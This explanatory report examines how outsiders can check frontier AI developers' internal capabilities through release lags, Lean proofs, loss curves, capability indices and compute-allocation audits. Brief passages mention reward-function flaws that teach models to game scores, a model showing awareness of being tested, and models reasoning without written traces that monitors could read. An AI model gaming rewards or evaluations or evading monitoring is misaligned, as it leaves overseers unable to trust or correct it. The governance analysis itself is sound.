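An outsider can apply these figures to a company that has disclosed nothing, but the sample is small and includes only OpenAI and Anthropic models that the companies chose to discuss. 机器之心 noted that after Anthropic published its loss curve, people online called on Google to do the same.

The sample also favours short lags, because an outsider can measure a lag only once it has ended. Suppose a company releases half of its models after two months and the other half after ten. Someone who looks six months after training sees only the quick releases and concludes that the average lag is two months, when it is six. The lags for the September and November models on Anthropic's chart are still running, so they can't be measured yet. A model that a company never releases doesn't enter the average.

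For a model like that, one can ask instead when an equally good model became public. Fable 5.1, released in September, scored 174.6, so a public model passed Model 2's approximate score of 171.4 seven to eleven weeks after 15 July. This comparison uses the AECI, though, and may not hold for research work, where Model 2 seems to have been unusually strong.

Some internal models are not products awaiting release. The olympiad model was a research prototype, and the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different version from the one it had tested in December. A prototype may need a lot of computing power for each answer or perform poorly outside its speciality. It establishes a lower bound on what the company can achieve, but it doesn't show that staff have a generally better assistant than customers do.

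Developers also delay releases for different reasons, which affect how long the next delay is likely to be. OpenAI spent much of the time before GPT-4's release on safety work, and such delays may lengthen as models become more dangerous. High serving costs can also hold a model back, but these tend to fall. Anthropic estimated that Fable 5.1 would cost customers about 25% less than Fable 5 for typical work. Governments can intervene too. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under US export controls on 12 June, three days after releasing them. Mowshowitz suggests that Model 2 may have been too specialised to sell or too dangerous to release, or that Anthropic may have worried about speeding up its rivals. An outsider who knows only that a model is unreleased can't tell which reason applies.

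A deliberate slowdown would change the pattern again. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. If Anthropic keeps releasing models it already has during the delay, the gap between its internal and public models would shrink, even if it releases them no faster than before.

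The length of the lag also depends on who counts as the public. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, but it has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards, is open only to organisations that Anthropic has approved. On the AECI, the lag for this model ended on 9 November, but most people still can't use some of its hacking and biology skills. Ordinary users may not get the full 179.4 points either, because Anthropic tested the Claude models in their best internal set-up.

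### A short gap or a widening one

Competition gives companies a strong reason to keep the gap short, because a developer that held back its best model for a year would lose customers to rivals with better products. Consistent with this, Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within five months. Fable 5.2 was stronger than the August internal model, and cheaper and faster than Fable 5.1. None of the dated cases from 2026 shows the public waiting as long for a given level of general capability as it did for GPT-4, although lags that have not yet ended could change that.

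Acharya and Delaney, by contrast, argue that systems considerably ahead of anything the public can use are increasingly staying inside companies. They are concerned partly because abilities useful for cyberattacks or for designing biological weapons appear first in internal models, where the public, policymakers and outside auditors can't see them. The models also help build their successors, so if someone stole or tampered with one, the damage could carry over into later generations.

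The olympiad model is a good example of what they describe, but one example can't establish a trend. Anthropic's later figures don't show a clear one either. Its internal models led its best public model by about 4.5 points in April 2026, 1.5 in July and 6.9 in November, though the July figure may be too low for the reason Mowshowitz gives.

Timing explains some of this unevenness. The gap grows as a company improves its internal models, then shrinks when it releases one. If a company releases a new best model every ten weeks, and each is eight weeks old on release day, the public is eight weeks behind on that day and 18 weeks behind just before the next release. An outsider who measures the gap once may find it at either extreme. The November figure is more striking because Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 that month, so the gap should have been close to its smallest.

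The two readings disagree less than they seem to, since one is mostly about months and the other about capability. The public's wait has probably become shorter since GPT-4, or at least no longer, but models now improve more in each month of waiting. Epoch AI finds that models without special reasoning training improved by only 6 points a year. At that rate, models would have improved by about 3.5 points in the seven months before GPT-4's release, roughly half of the November model's lead. But the average rate understates the earlier gap, because GPT-4 was a far bigger improvement over GPT-3.5, the best model OpenAI then offered, than that rate suggests. The real gap in late 2022 may therefore have been as large as today's or larger. The evidence that the gap has widened is stronger for 2026 alone, when progress sped up and the lag in months did not clearly shrink to match.

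For a government, a gap of two or three months may already be too long, because checking also takes time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. It published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after that date. By then, according to the December charts, Anthropic already had its September model.

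## What can a developer prove by publishing results and measurements?

Outside reviews such as METR's take time, and most outsiders never get the access METR had. A developer can publish its own evidence much sooner. Anyone can check some of this evidence, such as a mathematical proof, without seeing the model. When the evidence is a number from an internal test, readers have to trust the company that measured it.

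### Proofs that a computer can check

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. A small program at the core of Lean accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms or from steps already accepted. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main library, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

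People still have to check two things, though they don't have to read all 17 million lines. The first is that the proof has no gaps. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing argument, and a simple search will find the word. When OpenAI published ten proofs by an unreleased version of its Astra model in August 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that the files contained no "sorry". The second is that the formal statement in the file expresses the intended theorem. Lean can confirm that the proof establishes the statement, but a person has to confirm that the statement means what it should. The Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines to state in Lean, so a specialist can check that statement by reading it.

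A proof that passes both checks supports a lower-bound claim even if outsiders have no access to the model. A sceptic could still suspect the company of passing off human work as the model's. That would be very hard to believe of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians have been trying to prove for more than 160 years. The suspicion is more reasonable for an obscure problem that a few experts could have solved in a month.

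Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that OpenAI faced a backlash in October 2025 after some of its researchers promoted mathematical breakthroughs by GPT-5, and that one of its vice-presidents deleted a post about them. GPT-5 had found solutions that mathematicians had already published. Those solutions could have passed every check in Lean.

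### What a list of successes leaves out

A proof shows that somebody reached a result, but not how much of the work the model did. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof therefore sets a lower bound on what a skilled mathematician and Claude can do together, but it is less certain what Claude could have done alone.

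On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI says a single AI agent produced almost all of them from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). But Leech, Fraser and Grietzer found in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that only ten of the proofs came with their prompts. A prompt can contain a useful hint, so for all but those ten proofs, outsiders must take OpenAI's word for how much help the model had.

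Outsiders also need to know how often the model failed. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection" of ten results, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that the company hadn't mentioned how many problems the model had failed to solve. In October, OpenAI disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The model had solved 372 of them, or about 9%. If OpenAI had published only the 372 successes, readers couldn't have distinguished this model from one that solved 372 out of 400 problems.

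Even a published success rate depends on what counts as a success. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems. That is about 234 problems, or 6% of those it tried. It claimed to have solved only special cases of another 27%. About 42% of the results had a complete Lean certificate, but four days after the release nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for advanced mathematics.

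The success rate also depends on which problems the company chooses. An earlier OpenAI announcement reported a rate of 45%. The same model can score 9% on one set of problems and 45% on another, and solving 9% of very hard problems may be the greater achievement.

Cost matters too, because it limits how often a company can use a capability. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each October result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, all 4,000 attempts cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $10,800 per success. In August, OpenAI put the cost of the tokens "needed to find solutions to these problems" at roughly $2,000. That was apparently the total for all ten problems, but Willison took it as the cost of each one. Either way, the figure seems to leave out failed attempts.

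Outsiders can remove several of these doubts by setting the problems themselves. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians issued First Proof, ten problems from their own unpublished work, and gave AI one week to solve them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) covers an internal model's attempts at all ten, so OpenAI couldn't choose favourable problems or hide failures. The model couldn't have found the answers online, and the deadline limited how much people could help. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* reports that OpenAI first claimed six solutions and then withdrew one. That left at least five that were probably right.

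The mistake shows the weakness of relying on experts to judge long written arguments. In a future contest, the organisers could write the formal statements in advance and accept only Lean proofs. They would also need more problems, because five successes out of ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 81% at the 95% confidence level.

None of this puts an upper bound on what a model can do. The October model might have solved many more of the 4,000 problems with 30 hours of computing on each instead of about three. A company that publishes its model's proofs may also have a model that is just as good at hacking, and it has strong reasons not to demonstrate that ability.

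### What pretraining loss measures

Companies can also publish measurements of the models themselves. On 22 November 2026 Pachocki released the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI had measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of the training data.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If a model gives the three correct tokens after "I" probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the negative logarithms of those probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22. The loss is their average, 0.77.

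On OpenAI's chart, GPT-4o has a loss of 0.904 and GPT-6.2 Astra has 0.761. This means that GPT-4o typically gives the correct token a probability of 40% (e^−0.904), and Astra gives it 47% (e^−0.761). The difference compounds with every token, so over a typical passage of 100 tokens, Astra gives the correct text a probability about 1.6 million times as high as GPT-4o does.

Pachocki argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict, and that the rest of a developer's work puts that intelligence to use. Loss, which measures prediction error, is also practical because it is a single number, it doesn't become too easy for better models the way benchmarks do, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

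Pachocki's proposal for common limits goes further than publishing a curve. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he expects transformative new capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones. Before crossing a limit, developers would need to reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. OpenAI's unreleased November model had already reached a loss of 0.732. At the speed Cotra and Denain found for 2026, OpenAI would reach 0.70 about two and a half months after that model, and 0.68 after about four months.

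However, loss is a poor guide to which abilities will appear. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would arrive at which point on OpenAI's scale. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that a lower loss doesn't even guarantee more correct predictions. Suppose model A gives the correct token a 60% probability nine times out of ten, and 0.1% the other time. Model B gives it 60% eight times and 30% the other two times, when it prefers a wrong token. A's first choice is right more often, but its loss is 1.15 and B's is 0.65, because A's single confident mistake raises its loss so much.

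### A score that combines many benchmarks

When Kaplan replied on 4 December, he published Anthropic's loss curve together with its AECI scores, which include what models learn from reinforcement learning. According to the online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index behind the AECI uses item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. In its simplest form, the expected score of a model with capability C on a benchmark of difficulty D is

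1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a describes how sharply scores rise with capability. If D is 140 and a is 0.1, a model with a capability of 130 should score 27% and one with 150 should score 73%. In practice nobody knows C, D or a beforehand, so a program searches for the values that best reproduce all the scores people have collected. Two models that never took the same test can then be placed on one scale, as long as enough other models connect their tests.

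The method still needs hard benchmarks. On the same test, a model at 180 should score 98.2% and one at 186 should score 99.0%. A few badly written questions could hide that difference.

Anthropic's version, the AECI, uses about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own, according to a companion page titled *Epoch AI*. Few results connect the two collections, so AECI scores don't exactly match those on the public index. For example, o3 scores 147 on Epoch AI's index and 149 on Anthropic's. Outsiders can't recalculate the AECI without Anthropic's private test results.

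Kaplan used the two measures together to show what loss misses. 机器之心 gives these figures from Anthropic's charts:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic's August internal model | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
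| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The three Claude Sonnet models gained more than ten points with no visible change in loss. The gap between GPT-4o and o3 is larger, at 22 points, which is more than a year and a half of progress at Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gap to reinforcement learning. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

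The mismatch also occurs in newer models. Anthropic's August model had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but a lower AECI score. An outsider who saw only the loss curve would have wrongly ranked the August model above Opus 5.5.

### Why the numbers don't transfer between companies

A lower loss per token doesn't necessarily mean that a model predicts text better, because models split words into different numbers of tokens. Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and GPT-6.2 Astra has 0.761, but Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word. Suppose two models both give the correct word a 40% probability. The model that treats the word as one token has a loss of 0.92, while the model that splits it into three has an average loss of 0.31, because the same total is divided among three tokens.

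Dividing the total loss by the number of characters, rather than tokens, would correct for this. When Davidmanheim raised the problem, OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for it wouldn't be hard. But each company also measured loss on its own code, and one company's code may be more predictable than another's. A fair comparison requires testing every model on the same text, which no developer has trained on.

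According to oaoage, Kaplan thinks outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels. Comparing slopes can also mislead, because splitting each word into three tokens cuts both the loss per token and any improvement in it to a third. Comparing a company's curve with its own earlier results is safer, but this can fail too if the company changes how it divides text, as OpenAI did between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this change. He also notes that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI acknowledged that its test sample was small.

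The AECI scores both companies' models on one scale, but Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal set-up and OpenAI's models in their public set-up. Fable 5.2's three-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 176.4, may therefore be partly due to elicitation.

### How a company could steer the figures

A number becomes less trustworthy once something depends on it. Under a common limit, a company would want its loss to look high, and 机器之心 summarises several ways Kaplan thinks this could happen even without deliberate cheating. A developer could change how it lowers the learning rate near the end of pretraining, train partly for a different objective, or let the format of the test text drift away from that of the model's training text. After reinforcement learning, the finished model might still be just as good.

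A company could also use a cruder trick and mix each prediction with 10% random noise during the test. The probability of each correct token would fall by about a tenth, and the loss would rise by about 0.105. At OpenAI's recent pace, that would hide eight months of progress, and the company could switch the noise off afterwards.

Kaplan argues that a capability index is harder to push down, because a company would have to either sell a worse product or lie, and an auditor could more easily catch a lie. The point about selling a worse product holds for models on sale, but much less for internal ones, because no customer will complain if a company reports scores for a weakened copy while its staff use the full version. To detect that, an auditor would have to check whether the tested model is the one staff use.

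People disagree about how easily a developer could manipulate a model's loss. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a developer could surely raise the loss while barely harming the abilities the developer cares about. Davidmanheim replied that most other plausible measures would be easier to game, but agreed that deliberate sabotage on a known set of text would be trivial.

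A company trying to impress investors would instead want to exaggerate its results. It could lower the model's loss by training on the test text, or raise its AECI score by training on material that resembles the benchmarks. If the company later releases the model, outsiders can partly check the results by running their own tests. They normally still can't check the loss, because reinforcement learning has changed the model's predictions by the time customers get it.

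### What a limit should be based on

Kaplan also objects that a limit on loss could make development more dangerous by giving companies a reason to put smaller base models through much heavier reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a flaw in how one of them assigns rewards can teach a model to raise its score in unintended ways.

As evidence, Kaplan compared four models that entered this later stage of training at about the same time. On an automated test of misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. The models with the larger and stronger base behaved better. Kaplan calls the result preliminary, and the evidence may be weaker than it looks because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested.

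OpenAI has contrary evidence. As loss falls, its models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects monitoring models to improve as well. The disagreement is over whether monitors will keep up, and nobody has shown that they will.

His alternative keeps loss as an early warning and adds a general capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside evaluators to test internal models directly, and Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting them. These additions would make the limit harder to game but also harder to apply, because someone would have to decide what happens when the measures disagree. Stein-Perlman objects to any limit on individual models because a company could keep improving its methods while it waited,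 then advance quickly once the limit rose.

### Measuring how much research AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic published a snapshot of its measures of AI-led research and agent oversight. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains that the company looks at internal data because public benchmarks can't measure how much AI speeds up AI development. Public benchmarks are also becoming less useful as models approach the maximum scores. On one test of reproducing research results, scores rose from about 20% to near the maximum in fifteen months.

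The share of research that AI performs can be high even if AI has barely sped research up. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected to this kind of measure because AI also changes which work a company does. For example, a team that used to run 100 experiments a month could still run those 100 while AI agents run another 900 that nobody would have bothered with before. AI would then perform 90% of the experiments, but research might be only slightly faster.

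Translating staff productivity into overall progress is just as uncertain. In April 2026 Anthropic reported the fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview, and estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take an effect roughly ten times larger. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that progress would double if staff really worked about five times as fast. By that guess, Anthropic was already close to doubling its pace. METR later found that AI had almost doubled the speed of Anthropic's research, but this doesn't show which estimate was right, because the company had stronger models by October.

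Measures of oversight cover only the agent activity that a company records. If a company reviews 99% of recorded actions but a fifth of all actions go unrecorded, it reviews about 79% of all actions. A high figure is therefore reassuring only if the records are complete. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations monitor these measures, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. It also expects the numbers to shift if developers agree to slow down, so evaluators would have to work out whether behaviour had really changed or only the way it was counted.

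### What an outsider would need

Published evidence varies a great deal in how much access a check requires.

| What the developer publishes | Claim it can support | What an outsider needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| A computer-checked proof | A lower bound for the model and any human helpers | The proof file, free software and someone who understands the formal statement |
| A success rate | A lower bound, with an indication of reliability | A list of problems fixed in advance, and records of every attempt and prompt |
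| A loss curve | The pace of progress in pretraining | The base models and unseen text that the outsider chooses |
| AECI scores | A lower bound on general capability, and the pace of progress | Raw results, test settings and a chance to run new tests |
| The share of research done by AI | The pace of automation | Clear definitions and a random sample of the work records |

An evaluator could run each company's base models on a secret collection of text and report the average loss per character. This would make the companies' results comparable without revealing how they trained their models. The evaluator would have to replace the text regularly, in case it leaked into someone's training data.

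A company that wanted to show it had kept to one of Pachocki's limits would need an accurate curve and evidence that the chart left out no model beyond the limit. To check that nothing was left out, an outsider would need to know what else the company's computers had been training.

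## What do reports on computing power reveal about capability?

Training a large model takes thousands of chips, a building to put them in and the electricity to run them, and outsiders can see some of this even if the company leaves the model off a chart. In a brief on verifying frontier AI, the UN (2025) adds that people can measure computing power in standard units, and that only a few companies have enough of it. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic has called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process".

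*AI leaders say they want transparency* (Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler, 2026) asks developers to start by publishing the training compute of every model. The aim is to learn how much of AI's recent progress comes from more compute and how much from better methods. Progress that depends on compute may slow down because chip factories, power plants and grid connections take years to build. Better methods face no such limits, and could improve models so quickly that governments would have little time to react. A companion piece, *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026), points out that companies already keep these figures for regulators and could publish them the same day.

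Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated in recent years but still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Outsiders can't check his view without the training figures.

### Counting the operations

The usual estimate of the compute needed to pretrain a language model is

FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Many models use only some of them, the active ones, for any given token. For each active parameter and token, making the prediction takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations, which makes six.

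A model with 200 billion active parameters, trained on 30 trillion tokens, therefore needs about

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

Analysts can work out the same total from the chips, often using Nvidia's H100 as a standard unit. If an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, about a fifth of its maximum rated speed for 8-bit arithmetic, the run takes 25 million chip-hours, or a little over ten days on 100,000 chips. An auditor who knows the model's size and has the chip records can check one figure against the other.

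Outsiders usually have to rely on estimates of training compute. Epoch AI's indirect estimates can be off by a factor of 30 or more, according to Bachler and colleagues. If Epoch AI estimated 10^26 FLOP for a model, the true figure could be 3 × 10^24 or 3 × 10^27. About half of the notable models have no estimate, and Ritchie notes that these include almost every leading model of the past year. Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude models had typically been too high.

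### Why a fixed threshold becomes a weaker guide

Some laws use a fixed amount of training compute to decide which models they cover, on the assumption that more compute produces a more capable model. This has been true over long periods. *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)* (Parekh, 2026) cites *New York Times* figures of 1.8 × 10^19 operations for GPT-1 in 2018 and nearly 10^27 for GPT-6 Astra in 2026.

Training compute is a much poorer guide for comparing models from the same year. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to Kaplan, some of these models advanced the frontier. A threshold of 10^26 would have missed them. A ranking by training compute would also have put GPT-6 Astra about ten times or more ahead of them, which is far from how they compare in use.

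Computing power also becomes a weaker guide to capability every year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If so, a developer can now match last year's 10^26 FLOP model with about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and next year will need less than 3 × 10^24. A regulator could keep up by lowering the threshold sixfold each year, but the rule would then cover more and more companies, most of them far from the frontier, because smaller runs are cheaper.

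*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much compute each took to develop. The compute used to develop the more demanding innovations doubled each year, but the analysis suggests that compute caps alone would be unlikely to slow this kind of research much. A company could therefore report no large training runs for six months and still end that period able to train a much better model.

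### Compute that the formula leaves out

The formula covers only pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model also has to generate attempts at tasks, which takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. If the 200-billion-parameter model generated 10 trillion tokens of attempts, that would take 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Training on all of them would take another 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The model's total would rise from 3.6 × 10^25 to 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a report that covered only pretraining would omit almost a third of the total.

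Developers also have to decide which computing to count. If a large model writes training text for a small one, the small model's own training may need very little compute, even though the large model needed a lot. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that ambiguities like this create loopholes in rules based on thresholds. They propose seven principles meant to close these loopholes without discouraging safety work. If safety training counted towards a threshold, for example, a company just below the threshold would have a reason to do less of it.

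Training compute figures don't cover what happens when people use the model. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. None of the models the institute tested could complete it until testers allowed at least 30 million tokens. For a model with 200 billion active parameters, processing 30 million tokens takes roughly 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a millionth of its training compute. The extra budget can decide whether the model succeeds, even though it would be too small to notice in the company's compute report.

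### Reporting what all the chips are doing

Most of a developer's research compute goes to work other than final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that final runs accounted for about 12% of the research and development compute of MiniMax, a Chinese developer, in 2025, excluding its video models. The share at OpenAI was similar. The rest goes to experiments, generating data, and models that are never released, and an outsider looking for hidden capability would most want to examine this part.

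Compute allocation is how a company divides its computing power between research, training, internal use and customers. Anthropic included it in its September 2026 snapshot because changes in allocation show where a developer is putting its effort. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) describes it as one of the easier measures for companies to track. The paper suggests that governments collect the figures confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals, while independent researchers make estimates from public sources.

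*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that almost any limit on AI research needs verified reports on how developers use their computing power, even if the limit doesn't mention computing power. Suppose a company promises to wait three months before using a new model for its own research. It could break the promise on any chips that nobody was monitoring. To believe the promise, outsiders would need to know how the company had used all its chips.

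Dean and Larsen set out how such a system could work in four steps.

First, the company logs every workload's chip-hours, chip type, time, and who or what started it. For research jobs, the log also points to the code and data. For jobs that run a finished model, it includes the model's name, the number of tokens and usually a transcript. If an AI agent launches a training job, the log links the training job's entry to the agent's, so an auditor can trace the job back to the agent.

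Next, the company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit and sorts the workloads by purpose. Dean and Larsen count a workload as capabilities research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. The company also estimates how much of its compute was idle, for instance because equipment had broken down or was new and not yet in use. Dean and Larsen give two invented examples of the result, one for a company going at full speed and one for a company that has slowed its research.

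| Use of compute | Full speed | Slowed down |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that later feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Programs that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The company then publishes the breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it has classed as unrelated to capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute in this category went to capabilities work, there is a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) that the sample would include at least some of it. If the share were a fiftieth, the chance would be 45%. The sample helps only if the descriptions are honest and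 detailed enough for a reader to recognise capabilities work.

In the last step, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish it where false statements carry penalties, such as in their financial reports. They expect this would also lead chief executives and boards to check the figures more carefully, since staff could be hiding work from them too.

Dean and Larsen want the system to support a limit on capabilities research. They roughly estimate that capping this research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration of AI research by a year. They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any given detail.

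### How much a 6% error could hide

Dean and Larsen don't consider the basic version of their system robust enough to verify a slowdown. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to get around the rules. Nobody has yet tested this on a real company.

How reassuring 6% is depends on what it is a percentage of. If it means 6% of all the company's compute, a company with one million H100-class chips could have 60,000 of them doing something other than what it reported. Over 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds, they could perform

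60,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP.

That is five times the compute of the example model, and more than Anthropic used for most of the Claude models it released in 2026. If the 6% applies only to the compute reported as capabilities research, and the company keeps to a 15% cap, the error amounts to 9,000 chips. In 90 days, those chips could perform about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is still most of the example model's compute.

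A company might not be able to use all of this computing power for one large training run, because such a run needs chips with fast connections to each other. Chips scattered across several sites would be better suited to small experiments or to generating attempts for reinforcement learning. Barnett's findings suggest that these uses matter too.

The same error may be acceptable for a claim about pace. If a company reports that it has cut capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 15%, and the error is at most 6% of total compute, the true share is no higher than 21%. Outsiders could be confident that the company had made a large cut, though it might still have trained an undeclared model.

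A constant percentage of compute also hides more capability each year. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown by about 3.3 times a year since 2022. If a company's fleet grows at that rate for a year and its algorithms become six times as efficient, it could then use 6% of its compute to build what would today take about 20 times as much compute as 6% of its current fleet provides.

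### Outside compute and disputed labels

Dean and Larsen worry most about two sources of error that can arise even if no one falsifies a log. One is compute owned by others. Developers already rent most of their chips from cloud companies, and they work with suppliers and partners that have their own chips. If a partner runs experiments or produces training data for a developer, the developer's log may be accurate and still omit that work. Plenty of such compute exists. Epoch AI estimates that the top frontier developers together probably use less than half of the world's total.

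The other is classification. A tool for finding mistakes in training data might make a model both safer and more capable, and a team that wanted to keep using it could truthfully describe it as safety research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, think the boundary is too fuzzy to define exactly. They note that a company couldn't argue its way around a rule that counted all its work as capabilities work, but such a rule would leave it no room to use compute for safety research or for serving customers. They therefore accept some exceptions and, in doubtful cases, would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up progress. They suggest dropping the exceptions for narrow safety work and product development if disputes become too frequent.

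Dean and Larsen recommend that companies state explicitly that they have no outside compute of this kind and haven't mislabelled capabilities work. A reader could then hold the company to a definite statement, and if the statement were false, a lawyer could show that more easily.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* is more sceptical of totals. It considers the hardest case, in which two hostile states are checking on each other. There, the total FLOP used to train a model, or the split between training and use, would reveal little about whether a state was following detailed rules. Inspectors would need evidence about individual workloads, in a form nobody could alter later. Dean and Larsen's logs describe individual workloads, but the company writes them itself unless its hardware signs its own usage records.

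### What outsiders can estimate for themselves

Anyone checking a company's log also needs to know how many chips it should list. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how Epoch estimates this number without access to the companies.

OpenAI disclosed that its computing capacity drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. How many chips that much power can run depends on the type of chip. By Epoch AI's figures, a gigawatt can run about 690,000 H100s, or enough of the newer GB200 chips to match the computing power of 1.2 million H100s. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's mix of chips resembled Nvidia's sales, with a delay for installation, and estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

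Spending provides a separate check. If a company pays $3.58 billion a year for compute and an H100 costs $1.95 an hour, it is renting about

3.58 × 10^9 / (1.95 × 8,760) ≈ 210,000 chips,

since a year has 8,760 hours. This is how Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2024. The same approach gives 1.64 million for OpenAI at the end of 2025, close to the estimate from power. For a year earlier the two methods differ more, at 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power.

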